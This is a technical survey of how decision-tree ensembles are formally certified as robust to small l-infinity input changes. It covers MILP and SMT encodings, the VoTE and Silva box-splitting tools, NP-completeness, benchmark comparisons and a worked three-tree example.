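# Certifying decision-tree ensembles against ℓ∞ perturbations: exact and bounded verification methods since 2019

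## What it means to certify a tree ensemble

Certifying a classifier at an input means proving that no small change to the input changes the prediction. For tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, "small" usually means that all features may change at once, each by at most ε. The proof must cover infinitely many nearby inputs, so testing a sample of them is not enough.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes tree ensembles as routine in many applications, especially in finance, where data come as tables. According to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), gradient-boosted trees were the strongest predictors on tables for two decades, but the best tabular foundation models (networks pretrained for tabular data) now rank well ahead of them on two broad benchmarks. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian,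 Tygar and Joseph, 2016) showed that tree ensembles can be accurate but fragile. It compared several kinds of model trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25% of the test images, the same as the neural network, but the tree ensembles were the least robust models under every distance measure tested.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Each internal node compares one feature with one threshold ("is x1 at most 0.6?") and sends the input left for yes and right for no, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree with only one question is a decision stump. Some trees combine several features in one question, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that the standard libraries normally use one feature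 per question, and everything below depends on this restriction.

An ensemble adds up the leaf values of its K trees, F(x) = f1(x) + … + fK(x), and for a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1 it predicts the sign of the sum. A random forest grows each tree on its own random resample of the training data, often considering only a random subset of the features at each split, and then averages the trees' outputs. The Python library scikit-learn averages the class probabilities in the leaves, whereas the original random forest let each tree cast one vote. Boosting instead grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the remaining errors of the sum so far.

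A verifier can treat trained random forests and boosted trees the same way. Boosted trees classify an input by the sign of the sum of their outputs. A random forest averages its trees' outputs, but dividing the sum by the number of trees does not change its sign. If the leaves hold probabilities for class +1, subtracting one half from each leaf makes the sum positive exactly when the average probability exceeds one half. XGBoost's tutorial *Introduction to Boosted Trees* calls the two "really the same models".

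The margin of an input x with true label y is y·F(x). It is positive when the prediction is correct, and its size is how much F(x) would have to change before the prediction changed. With more than two classes, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares the true class with one rival at a time. It pools the trees of both classes and flips the sign of one group, which gives a two-class problem with 2K trees. The rival that can be reached with the smallest perturbation determines the input's robustness.

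### The radius and the yes-or-no question

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x contains every input that differs from x by at most ε in each feature. With two features it is a square of side 2ε, and with d features it is a d-dimensional cube. Most of the sources rescale features to the range from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.1 means a tenth of each feature's range.

The minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, is the smallest ℓ∞ distance from x to an input with a different prediction. Kantchelian and colleagues posed this problem for tree ensembles under the name "optimal evasion", with ℓ∞ as one of four distances. Verifiers more often work on a yes-or-no version: for a fixed ε, does the ball contain any input with a different prediction? Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, put this in terms of the worst margin,

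G(x, y) = min y·F(x + δ), taken over all shifts δ with no entry larger than ε in size.

If G is positive, no input in the ball changes the class. If G is zero or negative, x is not robust at ε.

A method that decides whether a flip exists within a radius ε can also find r* by binary search, because a flip within ε is also within any larger radius. The search starts with an interval that contains r*, tests the midpoint, keeps the lower half if a flip exists within that radius and the upper half if none does, and repeats. Chen and colleagues use ten steps in all their experiments, which narrows the starting interval by a factor of 1,024.

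An attack that finds an input that changes the prediction gives an upper bound on r*, because r* can be no larger than the distance to that input, but a closer one may exist. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020), for example, describes a method that starts from a misclassified input and repeatedly moves to a closer one within a small neighbourhood. It stops when the neighbourhood contains no closer misclassified input, though there may still be one outside it.

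Given enough time, an exact verifier always determines correctly whether a flip exists, so the binary search can find r* to a precision set by its number of steps. A bounding verifier is always correct when it returns "robust", but it may return "unknown" for an input that is robust. The binary search treats "unknown" as if a flip existed, and the largest ε for which the verifier returns "robust" is a certified radius, a proven lower bound on r*.

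Estimates of the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction can differ widely between methods. For a boosted ensemble of 100 trees trained on the webspam dataset, Chen and colleagues reported averages over 500 inputs of 0.027 from an attack, 0.00076 from an exact solver and 0.0005 from their own bounding verifier. The attack overestimated the model's robustness by a factor of about 35. The verifier underestimated it by about a third, which is a safer error because it doesn't credit the model with robustness it lacks.

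Robust test error is the share of test inputs that the model already misclassifies or would misclassify after some perturbation within the ball. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, because each successful attack proves a failure, while bounding verifiers give an upper bound, because they count every "unknown" as a failure.

### Why gradients do not help

Attacks on neural networks mostly use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature, to move the input in the direction that most harms the prediction. On a tree ensemble, an input shifted by less than its distance to the nearest threshold reaches the same leaves, so F does not change. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and at the thresholds, where F jumps, it does not exist. (The gradient in "gradient boosting" measures how the training loss responds to the ensemble's output, not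 how the output responds to the input.) Chen and colleagues note that neural-network verifiers fail to transfer for a related reason: they were built for continuous functions, and the efficient ones mostly relax the activation functions inside the network.

A weak attack can make a tree ensemble look much more robust than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost models trained on cybersecurity data with ZOO, which estimates the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on the output. Their robustness index is the accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On a phishing dataset, the model scored 0.980 against ZOO, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 0.981. Square Attack, which tries random shifts inside the ℓ∞ ball and keeps those that help, lowered the same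 model's score to 0.362.

The number of queries does not explain the difference, since ZOO used 980 per input at each budget on the 48 phishing features and Square Attack used 150. In a separate test, raising ZOO's number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change the score. These are single runs on 300 test inputs, but the gap is far too wide for sampling noise. The 0.362 figure is the result of one random search, so the true figure could be lower.

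The flat steps that make gradients uninformative also make exact answers possible. Since the prediction can change only at a threshold, the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with one output. Certification therefore depends on which regions the ℓ∞ ball touches.

### Leaf boxes and the exact answer for one tree

The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval per feature whose ends may be infinite. Chen and colleagues compute these boxes by walking down the tree from the root, whose box is the whole input space. Suppose a node tests whether x_t ≤ η, and feature t runs from l to r in its box. The left child's box is the same except that the upper end for feature t becomes min(r, η), and the right child's is the same except that the lower end becomes max(l, η). Because equality sends an input left, each interval excludes its lower end and includes its upper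 end.

Here is a tree on two features, T3, small enough to do by hand. Its root asks whether x2 ≤ 0.2, and yes leads to a leaf with value −3. Otherwise it asks whether x2 ≤ 0.6, and yes leads to a leaf with value +1. Otherwise it asks whether x1 ≤ 0.4, and the value is −0.5 for yes and +0.5 for no. The walk gives four boxes:

- value −3: any x1, x2 ≤ 0.2
- value +1: any x1, 0.2 < x2 ≤ 0.6
- value −0.5: x1 ≤ 0.4, x2 > 0.6
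- value +0.5: x1 > 0.4, x2 > 0.6

They tile the plane without overlap, as the leaf boxes of a single tree always do.

The ℓ∞ distance from x to a box is the largest gap in any one feature, because a perturbation may change all features at once. The gap for feature t is 0 if x_t lies in the box's interval, x_t − r if it lies above, and l − x_t if it lies below. For a single tree, r* is the smallest distance from x to any leaf with the wrong label.

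If x = (0.5, 0.5) has label +1 and T3 alone classifies it by the sign of its leaf, two leaves give the wrong label. The −3 leaf has gaps of 0 and 0.3, so its ℓ∞ distance from x is 0.3. The −0.5 leaf has gaps of 0.1 and 0.1, so its distance is 0.1. The smaller distance gives r* = 0.1 for T3.

To reach the −0.5 leaf, x2 must exceed 0.6, so any shift larger than 0.1 is enough but a shift of exactly 0.1 is not. The minimum is therefore strictly an infimum, a limit that no input attains. Kantchelian and colleagues met the same problem in their solver and added a guard value of 0.0001 to move inputs past the split threshold. The distinction rarely matters in practice, though it can change a yes-or-no answer when ε coincides with a threshold.

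For a tree with n nodes and d features, this takes O(nd) time, since every box has d intervals. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues reduce this to O(n) by computing the distance during a depth-first traversal, which keeps one current box and one current distance. Moving to a child tightens a single interval, which never shrinks that feature's gap, so the child's distance is the larger of the parent's distance and the new gap. This takes one comparison per node, regardless of d. At each leaf with the wrong label, the algorithm compares the distance with the smallest found so far, and on the way back up it restores the old interval. One pass over the tree gives the exact r*.

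### Three trees together

We now add two stumps. T1 gives +2 if x1 ≤ 0.6 and −1 otherwise. T2 gives −1 if x1 ≤ 0.4 and +2 otherwise. The ensemble predicts the sign of T1 + T2 + T3. The input is still x = (0.5, 0.5) with label +1, so the margin equals the sum.

Picking one leaf from each tree in this ensemble gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, but only nine are leaf configurations. A leaf configuration is a combination whose boxes share at least one point, so that some input reaches all its leaves. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, call it an output configuration; "valid tuple", "clique" and "equivalence class" are other names for essentially the same object.

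| x1 | x2 | T1 | T2 | T3 | Margin | Distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0.4 | ≤ 0.2 | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | ≤ 0.2 | +2 | +2 | −3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| > 0.6 | ≤ 0.2 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −2 | 0.3 |
| ≤ 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | +2 | +2 | +1 | 5 | 0 |
| > 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 2 | just over 0.1 |
| ≤ 0.4 | > 0.6 | +2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | just over 0.1 |
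| 0.4 to 0.6 | > 0.6 | +2 | +2 | +0.5 | 4.5 | just over 0.1 |
| > 0.6 | > 0.6 | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | 1.5 | just over 0.1 |

The seven missing combinations are impossible because their leaves impose contradictory conditions. Four pair T1's −1 leaf with T2's −1 leaf, which would require x1 to be both above 0.6 and at most 0.4. The other three pair one of T3's upper leaves with a T2 leaf from the other side of 0.4.

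The input x sits in the fifth row, with margin 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. At ε = 0.2 the ball is the square from 0.3 to 0.7 in both features. It misses the three rows with x2 ≤ 0.2 and touches the other six. The worst margin among those six is 0.5, so x is robust at this radius, but only narrowly.

Only two rows have a negative margin, and both lie at distance 0.3, so r* = 0.3. The point (0.4, 0.2), with margin −2, is at this distance, and so is (0.7, 0.2). A ten-step binary search on the interval from 0 to 1 would test 0.5 (a flip exists), 0.25 (none), 0.375 (a flip exists) and so on, and would end up between 0.2998 and 0.3008.

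As ε grows, the worst margin falls in jumps. It is 5 for ε below 0.1, 0.5 for ε strictly between 0.1 and 0.3, and −2 at ε = 0.3. Neither the margin at x nor the worst margin at ε = 0.2 is enough to predict the drop to −2. The prediction flips only when both features change, so testing them one at a time would also miss it. Changing only x1 by any amount leaves a margin of at least 2, and changing only x2 by any amount leaves at least 1.

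Running the single-tree algorithm on each tree separately returns 0.1 all three times, not the ensemble's radius of 0.3. T1 turns negative just past x1 = 0.6, T2 at x1 = 0.4, and T3 just past x2 = 0.6 once x1 has fallen to 0.4. The ensemble's radius is three times as large because T1 and T2 are never negative at the same point. The tree-wise bound, which adds up each tree's worst leaf in the ball, is fast and sound but ignores this constraint. An exact method must account for which leaves can occur together.

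### How the combinations multiply

With three trees, checking every combination takes a minute. Each new tree multiplies the number of combinations by its number of leaves, so a fourth tree with four leaves would turn 16 combinations into 64. K trees with n leaves each have n^K combinations, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write as 2^(dK) for balanced trees of depth d. A modest forest of 20 trees of depth 10 has up to 2^200 combinations, a number with 61 digits.

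Many of these combinations are contradictory, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built their tool VoTE in the hope that discarding them would leave few enough to check. It explores the combinations tree by tree and drops a branch as soon as the intersection of boxes is empty. They tested it on a simulated collision-detection task with six features, checking robustness at ε = 0.05 around the test inputs. With trees of depth 10, verification took 56 seconds for a forest of 20 trees and 286 seconds for one of 25. The extra five trees multiplied the theoretical number of combinations by 2^50 but the running time by only about five, so the pruning clearly works.

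Verification of tree ensembles is not reliably fast. Retraining on noisy copies of the data made forests more robust but also filled out their branches, and verifying a 25-tree forest of depth 20 then took 53,387 seconds, almost fifteen hours. Boosted ensembles of depth 5 took only seconds, so the shape of the trees matters as much as their number. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports the same pattern on other data, with verification time growing exponentially, or as some large polynomial, in both the depth and the number of trees.

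Kantchelian and colleagues proved the underlying problem NP-complete, so no algorithm that solves it is likely to be fast on every ensemble. VoTE's forests had at most 25 trees, and its collision data had six features, while the boosted model for telling 2s from 6s had 1,000 trees over 784 pixels.

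## Exact answers from solvers and enumeration

The baseline for exact verification comes from the same 2016 paper in which Kantchelian and colleagues measured how fragile tree ensembles are. They wrote the search for the nearest input that flips the prediction as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gave it to a general-purpose solver. Other tools use a logical formula or work directly on the leaf boxes. All of these methods give the right answer if they finish, but they differ in how large an ensemble they can handle in a practical amount of time.

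### The NP-completeness proof

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and finding one would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

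Kantchelian and colleagues turn any 3-SAT formula into a tree ensemble. Feature i stands for variable i, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables in turn. Only one path through the tree matches values that make the clause false. The leaf on that path has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf has the value +1. In a formula with 13 clauses, the tree for the clause "A or not B or C" gives −13 when A is false, B is true and C is false.

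If an assignment satisfies every clause, all m trees give +1 and the sum is m. If it breaks any clause, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. The ensemble therefore has a positive output somewhere exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Checking a proposed input takes one pass through the trees, so the problem is also in NP, as NP-completeness requires.

The worst case can occur even with shallow trees, since these are only three questions deep. It can also occur when ε is small. If x has the value 0.5 in every feature, any ball around it contains points on both sides of every threshold, and so contains every assignment. However, the construction needs one feature for every variable in the puzzle and produces ensembles that learning algorithms would be unlikely to grow. Kantchelian and colleagues left open whether trained ensembles might be easy in practice.

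### The mixed-integer program

The MILP has a binary variable for each distinct question in the ensemble, equal to 1 if the answer is yes. The running example has five internal nodes but only four distinct questions, because T2 and T3 both ask whether x1 is at most 0.4:

- p1 = 1 if x1 ≤ 0.4
- p2 = 1 if x1 ≤ 0.6
- q1 = 1 if x2 ≤ 0.2
- q2 = 1 if x2 ≤ 0.6

A number that is at most 0.4 is also at most 0.6, so the program needs the constraints p1 ≤ p2 and q1 ≤ q2. In general, the variables for one feature, sorted by threshold, must never decrease. Each pair here can then take three values (both 0, only the second 1, or both 1), which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, one for each leaf configuration listed earlier.

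Each leaf also has a variable, which should be 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Call them u1 and u2 for T1 (values +2 and −1), v1 and v2 for T2 (−1 and +2), and w1 to w4 for T3 (−3, +1, −0.5 and +0.5). The consistency constraints tie them to the questions:

- T1: u1 = p2 and u2 = 1 − p2
- T2: v1 = p1 and v2 = 1 − p1
- T3, one leaf only: w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 = 1
- T3, root: w1 = q1
- T3, second question: w2 ≤ q2 ≤ 1 − (w3 + w4)
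- T3, third question: w3 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 − w4

The root's constraint is an equality because every input passes through the root, and a yes there always leads to a leaf on the yes side. The lower nodes have inequalities because an input may never reach them. If x2 is 0.1, for example, the input stops at T3's −3 leaf, and the answer to T3's third question has no effect on the tree.

Next comes the constraint that the prediction flips. Since x has label +1, the sum must fall to zero or below:

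2u1 − u2 − v1 + 2v2 − 3w1 + w2 − 0.5w3 + 0.5w4 ≤ 0

The ℓ∞ distance needs one more variable, b, which must be at least as large as the shift in every feature. From x1 = 0.5, the intervals on either side are both 0.1 away. From x2 = 0.5, the lowest interval is 0.3 away and the highest is 0.1 away. Leaving out the tiny guard value at the thresholds, the program is to minimise b subject to

- 0.1 − 0.1p2 + 0.1p1 ≤ b
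- 0.1 − 0.1q2 + 0.3q1 ≤ b

The minimum is b = 0.3, reached when q1 = q2 = 1 and p1 and p2 are both 1 or both 0. Those are the two configurations with a negative margin, and 0.3 is the r* found by hand earlier.

Kantchelian and colleagues declare only the question variables as binary, which gives the solver fewer variables to branch on. The leaf variables may take any value from 0 to 1, but once the answers are fixed, the constraints force exactly one leaf per tree to 1 and the rest to 0. The solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which produces a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on b. It then solves the program with one of these variables set to 0 and again with it set to 1, and drops any branch whose lower bound is no smaller than the value of b for the best flip found so far.

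The search is short if the fractional version of the problem is close to the integer problem. In their tutorial *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that this closeness often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables does. In the running example, the first lower bound is 0.14, less than half the true value of 0.3.

The program's size grows only linearly with the ensemble's, and the program is easy to extend. For example, if K yes-or-no features encode one category, exactly one of them must be 1. A single constraint, requiring K − 1 of the "at most 0.5" variables to equal 1, stops the solver from returning an input that breaks this rule. Changing the objective adapts the program to the other distances.

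For classifiers that distinguish 2s from 6s, the solver Gurobi found the smallest changes that flip the classification of 100 test images, both for the boosted ensemble of 1,000 depth-4 trees and for a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a hardened version of the boosted ensemble, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, by adding attacked copies of the training images in every boosting round, each with up to 28 altered pixels. Gurobi had not finished its search on this version after a day on a six-core machine.

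They settled for the best flip found within an hour, starting from the result of a fast attack. By that measure, the hardened model was harder to fool than the original by altering a few pixels, but easier to fool with small ℓ∞ shifts. The ℓ∞ finding holds even without the optimum, since the best flip found can only overestimate r*.

### Asking only whether a flip exists

Computing robust test error requires only the yes-or-no answer at a fixed ε, not the value of r*. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore changed the MILP into a feasibility problem, which has constraints but no objective to minimise.

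With ε = 0.2 in the running example, the second distance constraint becomes 0.1 − 0.1q2 + 0.3q1 ≤ 0.2. It cannot hold with q1 = 1, because the ordering constraint would then force q2 = 1 and the left side would be 0.3. So q1 must be 0, which rules out the −3 leaf and leaves three binary variables. The smallest sum among their six allowed combinations is 0.5, so the program has no solution and x is robust at 0.2.

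When ε is fixed, any split whose threshold lies outside the ball has the same outcome for every allowed perturbation, so the solver can treat it as a constant. The solver can also stop at the first perturbation that changes the prediction, without proving that no smaller one exists. Andriushchenko and Hein computed robust test error about two orders of magnitude faster on average this way.

Exact verification was still slow for the largest models. For an ensemble of 88 trees of depth 4, trained to be robust, checking all 1,990 test images of 2s and 6s at ε = 0.3 took 2.6 minutes, or about 0.08 seconds per image. But for a model that classified all ten digits, checking the 10,000 test images took 5.5 days, or about 48 seconds per image. That model had only 37 boosting rounds, but it needed a separate ensemble for each digit, and its trees could be 30 levels deep. Checking a similar model for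 images of clothing took 3.3 days at ε = 0.1.

A reported speed-up over "the MILP" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the comparison used the minimising form or the feasibility form. A verifier that answers only the yes-or-no question, and runs 100 times faster than the minimising form, may be no faster than the same MILP solver given the same question. The minimising form is a fair baseline for a method that returns r* itself, but a binary search that solves ten feasibility problems would still take about a tenth as long, going by the average figure. The real gain could be smaller, because problems with ε close to r* may take longer than average. Andriushchenko and Hein timed their own faster methods against the feasibility form, so their speed-ups do not have this flaw.

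### VeriGB: the ensemble as a logical formula

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of solver for the yes-or-no question. Its tool, VeriGB, writes the ensemble as a formula in satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines true-or-false logic with linear arithmetic. The SMT solver Z3 then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

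The encoding works upwards from the leaves. A leaf becomes the list of conditions on its path, joined by "and", together with a statement of the tree's output. A tree is its leaves joined by "or". For T2 this gives

(x1 ≤ 0.4 and t2 = −1) or (x1 > 0.4 and t2 = 2)

The full formula joins the formulas for the three trees with "and" and sets the total to t1 + t2 + t3. To test robustness at ε = 0.2, VeriGB would add the conditions that x1 and x2 each lie within 0.2 of 0.5 and that the prediction is wrong, which here means the total is at most 0. If Z3 finds a solution, its values of x1 and x2 are an attack. If there is no solution, x is robust. For pixels, which are whole numbers, the formula allows only whole-number values.

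VeriGB has two optimisations. Before calling Z3, it deletes every leaf whose path contains a condition that no point in the ball can meet. This takes only a comparison with each threshold, and at ε = 0.2 it removes T3's −3 leaf. With several classes, it also runs one thread for each rival class, which checks only whether that rival can outscore the originally predicted class. When one thread finds an attack, the others stop.

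Einziger and colleagues ran Z3 for up to ten minutes per input on a 36-core machine. Their digit models had 20 to 100 trees, and the perturbations were 1, 3 or 5 grey levels out of 256. At one grey level, with 100 trees, Z3 timed out on 0.5% of 200 images at depth 3, 41.5% at depth 8 and 60% at depth 10. With 50 trees of depth 10, it timed out on only 8.5%. For the 100 trees of depth 10, Z3 proved 15% of the images robust and found attacks on 25%, so the true robust share could be from 15% to 75%.

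Raising ε from one grey level to five increased the timeout rate only from 60% to 62.5%. This is probably because normally trained trees put many thresholds close to black or white, as Andriushchenko and Hein observed on the same kind of data. Most pixels are also close to black or white, so a shift of one level already crosses many thresholds.

More features did not make the problem harder in these tests. VeriGB also checked models that classify German traffic signs, with 43 classes and 3,072 colour values per image, and timed out on only about 1% of the images, even for large models. On house prices, where "robust" meant that the predicted price changed by at most $100,000, no checks timed out below 500 trees and 16% did at 500. But in that test only the six features that measure floor or land area could change, each by 160 square feet.

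### VoTE and Silva: splitting the ball into boxes

Every leaf region is a box, but general-purpose solvers make no special use of this. The intersection of two boxes is either empty or another box, and a few comparisons per feature determine which. VoTE enumerates leaf configurations using only these comparisons, taking the trees one at a time and discarding empty intersections.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani improved the enumeration by changing its order. When a question splits the current box in two, VoTE explores the smaller piece first, since it is more likely to become empty after a few more questions. This made random forests 1.4 to 2.5 times faster to verify on the collision data than always exploring the left piece first, and 7.9 to 11.2 times faster on handwritten digits.

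On digit recognition with trees of depth 10, VoTE could enumerate every leaf configuration over the whole input space for four trees, but it had not finished with five when Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run after 72 hours. Leaves from trees that split on different pixels are rarely incompatible, so enumeration can rule out few combinations.

VoTE's robustness tests let only a 5 × 5 window of pixels change at a time, by one grey level, and moved the window across the image. Under this restriction, VoTE could verify 300 boosted trees of depth 5 in 26 minutes. But the window covers only a tiny part of the ℓ∞ ball, which lets all 784 pixels change together. A forest of 25 trees of depth 10 was robust on 74.8% of the test images under the window. When another group ran VoTE with the full ball on a forest of the same size, it was robust on 25.7%. The two forests were trained separately,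 but their accuracies were almost identical, so most of the gap must come from the window.

That second test used a newer version of VoTE, which does not always have to list the leaf configurations. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) formalizes its algorithm. For the current box, VoTE adds up the trees' lowest possible values and, separately, their highest, which gives a range for the total. If this range settles the prediction, the box needs no further work. If not, VoTE picks a tree, splits the box along that tree's leaf boxes, and repeats the check on each piece.

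In the running example at ε = 0.2, the first box is the whole ball, and its sum ranges from −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5 to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. This is inconclusive, so VoTE splits the ball along T1. Where x1 ≤ 0.6, T1 gives +2 and the other two trees give at least −1 and −0.5, so the sum is at least 0.5. Where x1 > 0.6, T1 gives −1, but T2 must give +2 and T3 at least +0.5, so the sum is at least 1.5. Both pieces are safe, so x is robust. VoTE checks three boxes, whereas plain enumeration would check six leaf configurations.

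*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, a tool that works in much the same way. Silva uses abstract interpretation, a technique for checking computer programs that runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs instead of on a single input. The description may be larger than necessary, but it must never leave out a possible outcome. Silva describes sets as boxes (hyperrectangles) whose sides may be open or closed.

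For most programs, describing sets of values with shapes such as boxes loses precision, so a verifier that does this can only give bounds. Trees that test one feature at a time are an exception, because a test such as "x1 ≤ 0.4?" splits a box into exactly two boxes. Ranzato and Zanella prove that this kind of verifier is complete whenever its shapes can represent every split exactly, so with boxes Silva always reaches the right answer for these trees if it has enough time and memory. Trees that test the sum or difference of two features would need octagons instead.

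With several classes, Silva finds which labels are possible in each box. It rules out a label if another label's lowest score in the box is higher than that label's highest score. If only the original label remains, the box is safe. If the original label is ruled out, every point in the box is an attack, and Silva returns the whole box. Otherwise, it splits the box along the next tree, starting with the boxes that look most likely to contain an attack.

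Ranzato and Zanella tested Silva on all 10,000 images of the standard digit test set, letting every pixel change by one grey level, which is too little to see. Verifying a forest of 25 trees, each up to 25 levels deep, took 29 seconds in total. The forest classified 96.2% of the images correctly, but only 39.3% were both correct and robust. With 50 trees and a limit of one second per image, verification took 874 seconds and left about 3% of the images undecided.

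### Two comparisons, two winners

Ranzato and Zanella also compared Silva with VoTE on digits and found Silva faster on most of the larger ensembles. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the comparison in 2021 and found the opposite. The times below are in seconds for a full test set with a perturbation of one grey level, with each tool running on a single core in 2021.

| Ensemble | Silva, 2020 test | VoTE, 2020 test | Silva, 2021 test | VoTE, 2021 test |
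|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 20 | 11 | 51 | 21 |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 4,353 | 7,704 | 6,664 | 4,101 |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 8,289 | over 7 hours | 9,710 | 7,860 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 147 | 974 | 136 | 83 |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 9,459 | over 7 hours | 7,745 | 6,795 |

The 2021 test is better than the 2020 one because both tools ran on the same models, which were Silva's own, with the same limit of 60 seconds per image. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani converted the models to VoTE's format, then back again to check that nothing had changed. In 2020 the tools ran on separately trained models. On the largest ensembles, Silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image but VoTE had only an overall limit of seven hours, so a few very hard images could use up VoTE's time but not Silva's. In both comparisons the researchers' own tool did better,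 but the 2021 margins are modest, mostly below a factor of two on the large ensembles.

In the first test, in 2020, the two tools' robust shares differed by up to 3.6 percentage points. This should not happen with exact verifiers, and Ranzato and Zanella could not explain it. In the second test, which used identical models, the two tools found the same number of robust images whenever they solved the same number. The earlier difference probably came from the separately trained models.

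The tools differed far more in memory use than in speed. On the forest of 75 trees, Silva used 51 gigabytes and VoTE used 68 megabytes, 755 times less. VoTE follows one branch of splits to its end before starting the next, so its search never goes deeper than the number of trees, and its memory use grows linearly with that number. Silva probably needs more memory because it keeps a large collection of unfinished boxes.

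Low memory use makes it practical to check many images in parallel. With 32 cores, VoTE finished the same forest in 296 seconds, 26.5 times faster than the 7,860 seconds it took on one core. It left 95 images undecided, up from 84 on one core. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute the increase to the cores slowing each other down.

They also applied VoTE to ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They trained boosted ensembles of 200 trees of depth 10 to imitate its neural networks, and checked ten requirements that cover large regions of the input space. Most checks took about a second per model, and the slowest took about ten minutes. Before training, they had replaced every sample that broke a requirement, but VoTE still found violations of four of the ten.

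### Where the box methods slow down

Neither the number of trees nor the type of ensemble alone predicts verification time. The 200 trees for ACAS Xu were mostly quick to verify, while 75 shallower trees for digits were not. On digits, both tools needed far less time for 100 boosted trees than for a forest of 50 trees of the same depth.

Ranzato and Zanella found the reverse on the Sensorless dataset, which has 48 measurements from electric motors and 11 classes. When every feature could change by up to 1% of its range, Silva took 213 seconds for a forest of 30 trees of depth 10, but almost seven hours for 30 boosted trees of depth 7. They suggest that the cause is CatBoost, the library used to train the boosted trees, because it uses the same split across a whole level of a tree, which makes more leaves reachable. That cannot be the full explanation, since the boosted ensembles for digits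 also came from CatBoost and were the easier ones to verify.

Silva's running time on Sensorless rose steeply with the number of trees. For boosted trees of depth 7, it took 13 seconds with 15 trees, 108 seconds with 20, 8,203 seconds with 25 and 24,699 seconds with 30. With 25 trees, eight of the 10,000 test inputs accounted for at least 40% of the total time. Each of the eight took more than five minutes, and the slowest took 23 minutes, whereas Silva decided 99.79% of the inputs in under 30 seconds each.

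## Bounds that split the problem by feature or by tree

Exact verifiers slow down because they must work out which leaves can occur together. In June 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein described two calculations that avoid this work. When every tree is a stump, the worst margin can be found exactly with one small search per feature. For deeper trees, searching each tree separately gives a lower bound on the worst margin. Both calculations are fast enough to run during training, so they can also help produce robust ensembles.

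### Stumps: one search per feature

A stump tests a single feature. The stumps in an ensemble therefore fall into groups, one for each feature, and each group's total depends on that feature alone. The ℓ∞ ball separates in the same way because it is a cube: shifting one feature by ε leaves the full ε available for every other feature. (Under most other norms the features share one budget, and this step fails.) An attacker can therefore choose the worst value of each feature independently, and the worst margin is

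G(x, y) = G1 + G2 + … + Gd,

where Gk is the lowest total, multiplied by the label, that the stumps on feature k can give as x_k moves by at most ε.

The algorithm finds Gk in one sweep across the interval. It sums the stumps' values at the left end and sorts the thresholds inside the interval. It then moves right, adding each stump's jump to the running total at its threshold. Gk is the lowest total reached.

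In the running example, T1 and T2 are both stumps on x1, and at ε = 0.2 the sweep runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The total starts at 2 − 1 = 1. It rises to 4 past 0.4, where T2 goes from −1 to +2, and returns to 1 past 0.6, where T1 goes from +2 to −1. The exact worst margin of T1 + T2 is therefore 1. Neither stump has a threshold outside this interval, so their sum is positive at every input.

Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time is O(T log T) for T stumps. An ensemble with 100 stumps on 100 different features has 2^100 leaf configurations, but the sweeps compute only 200 totals, two per feature. This running time is consistent with the NP-completeness proof, which uses trees that each test three features.

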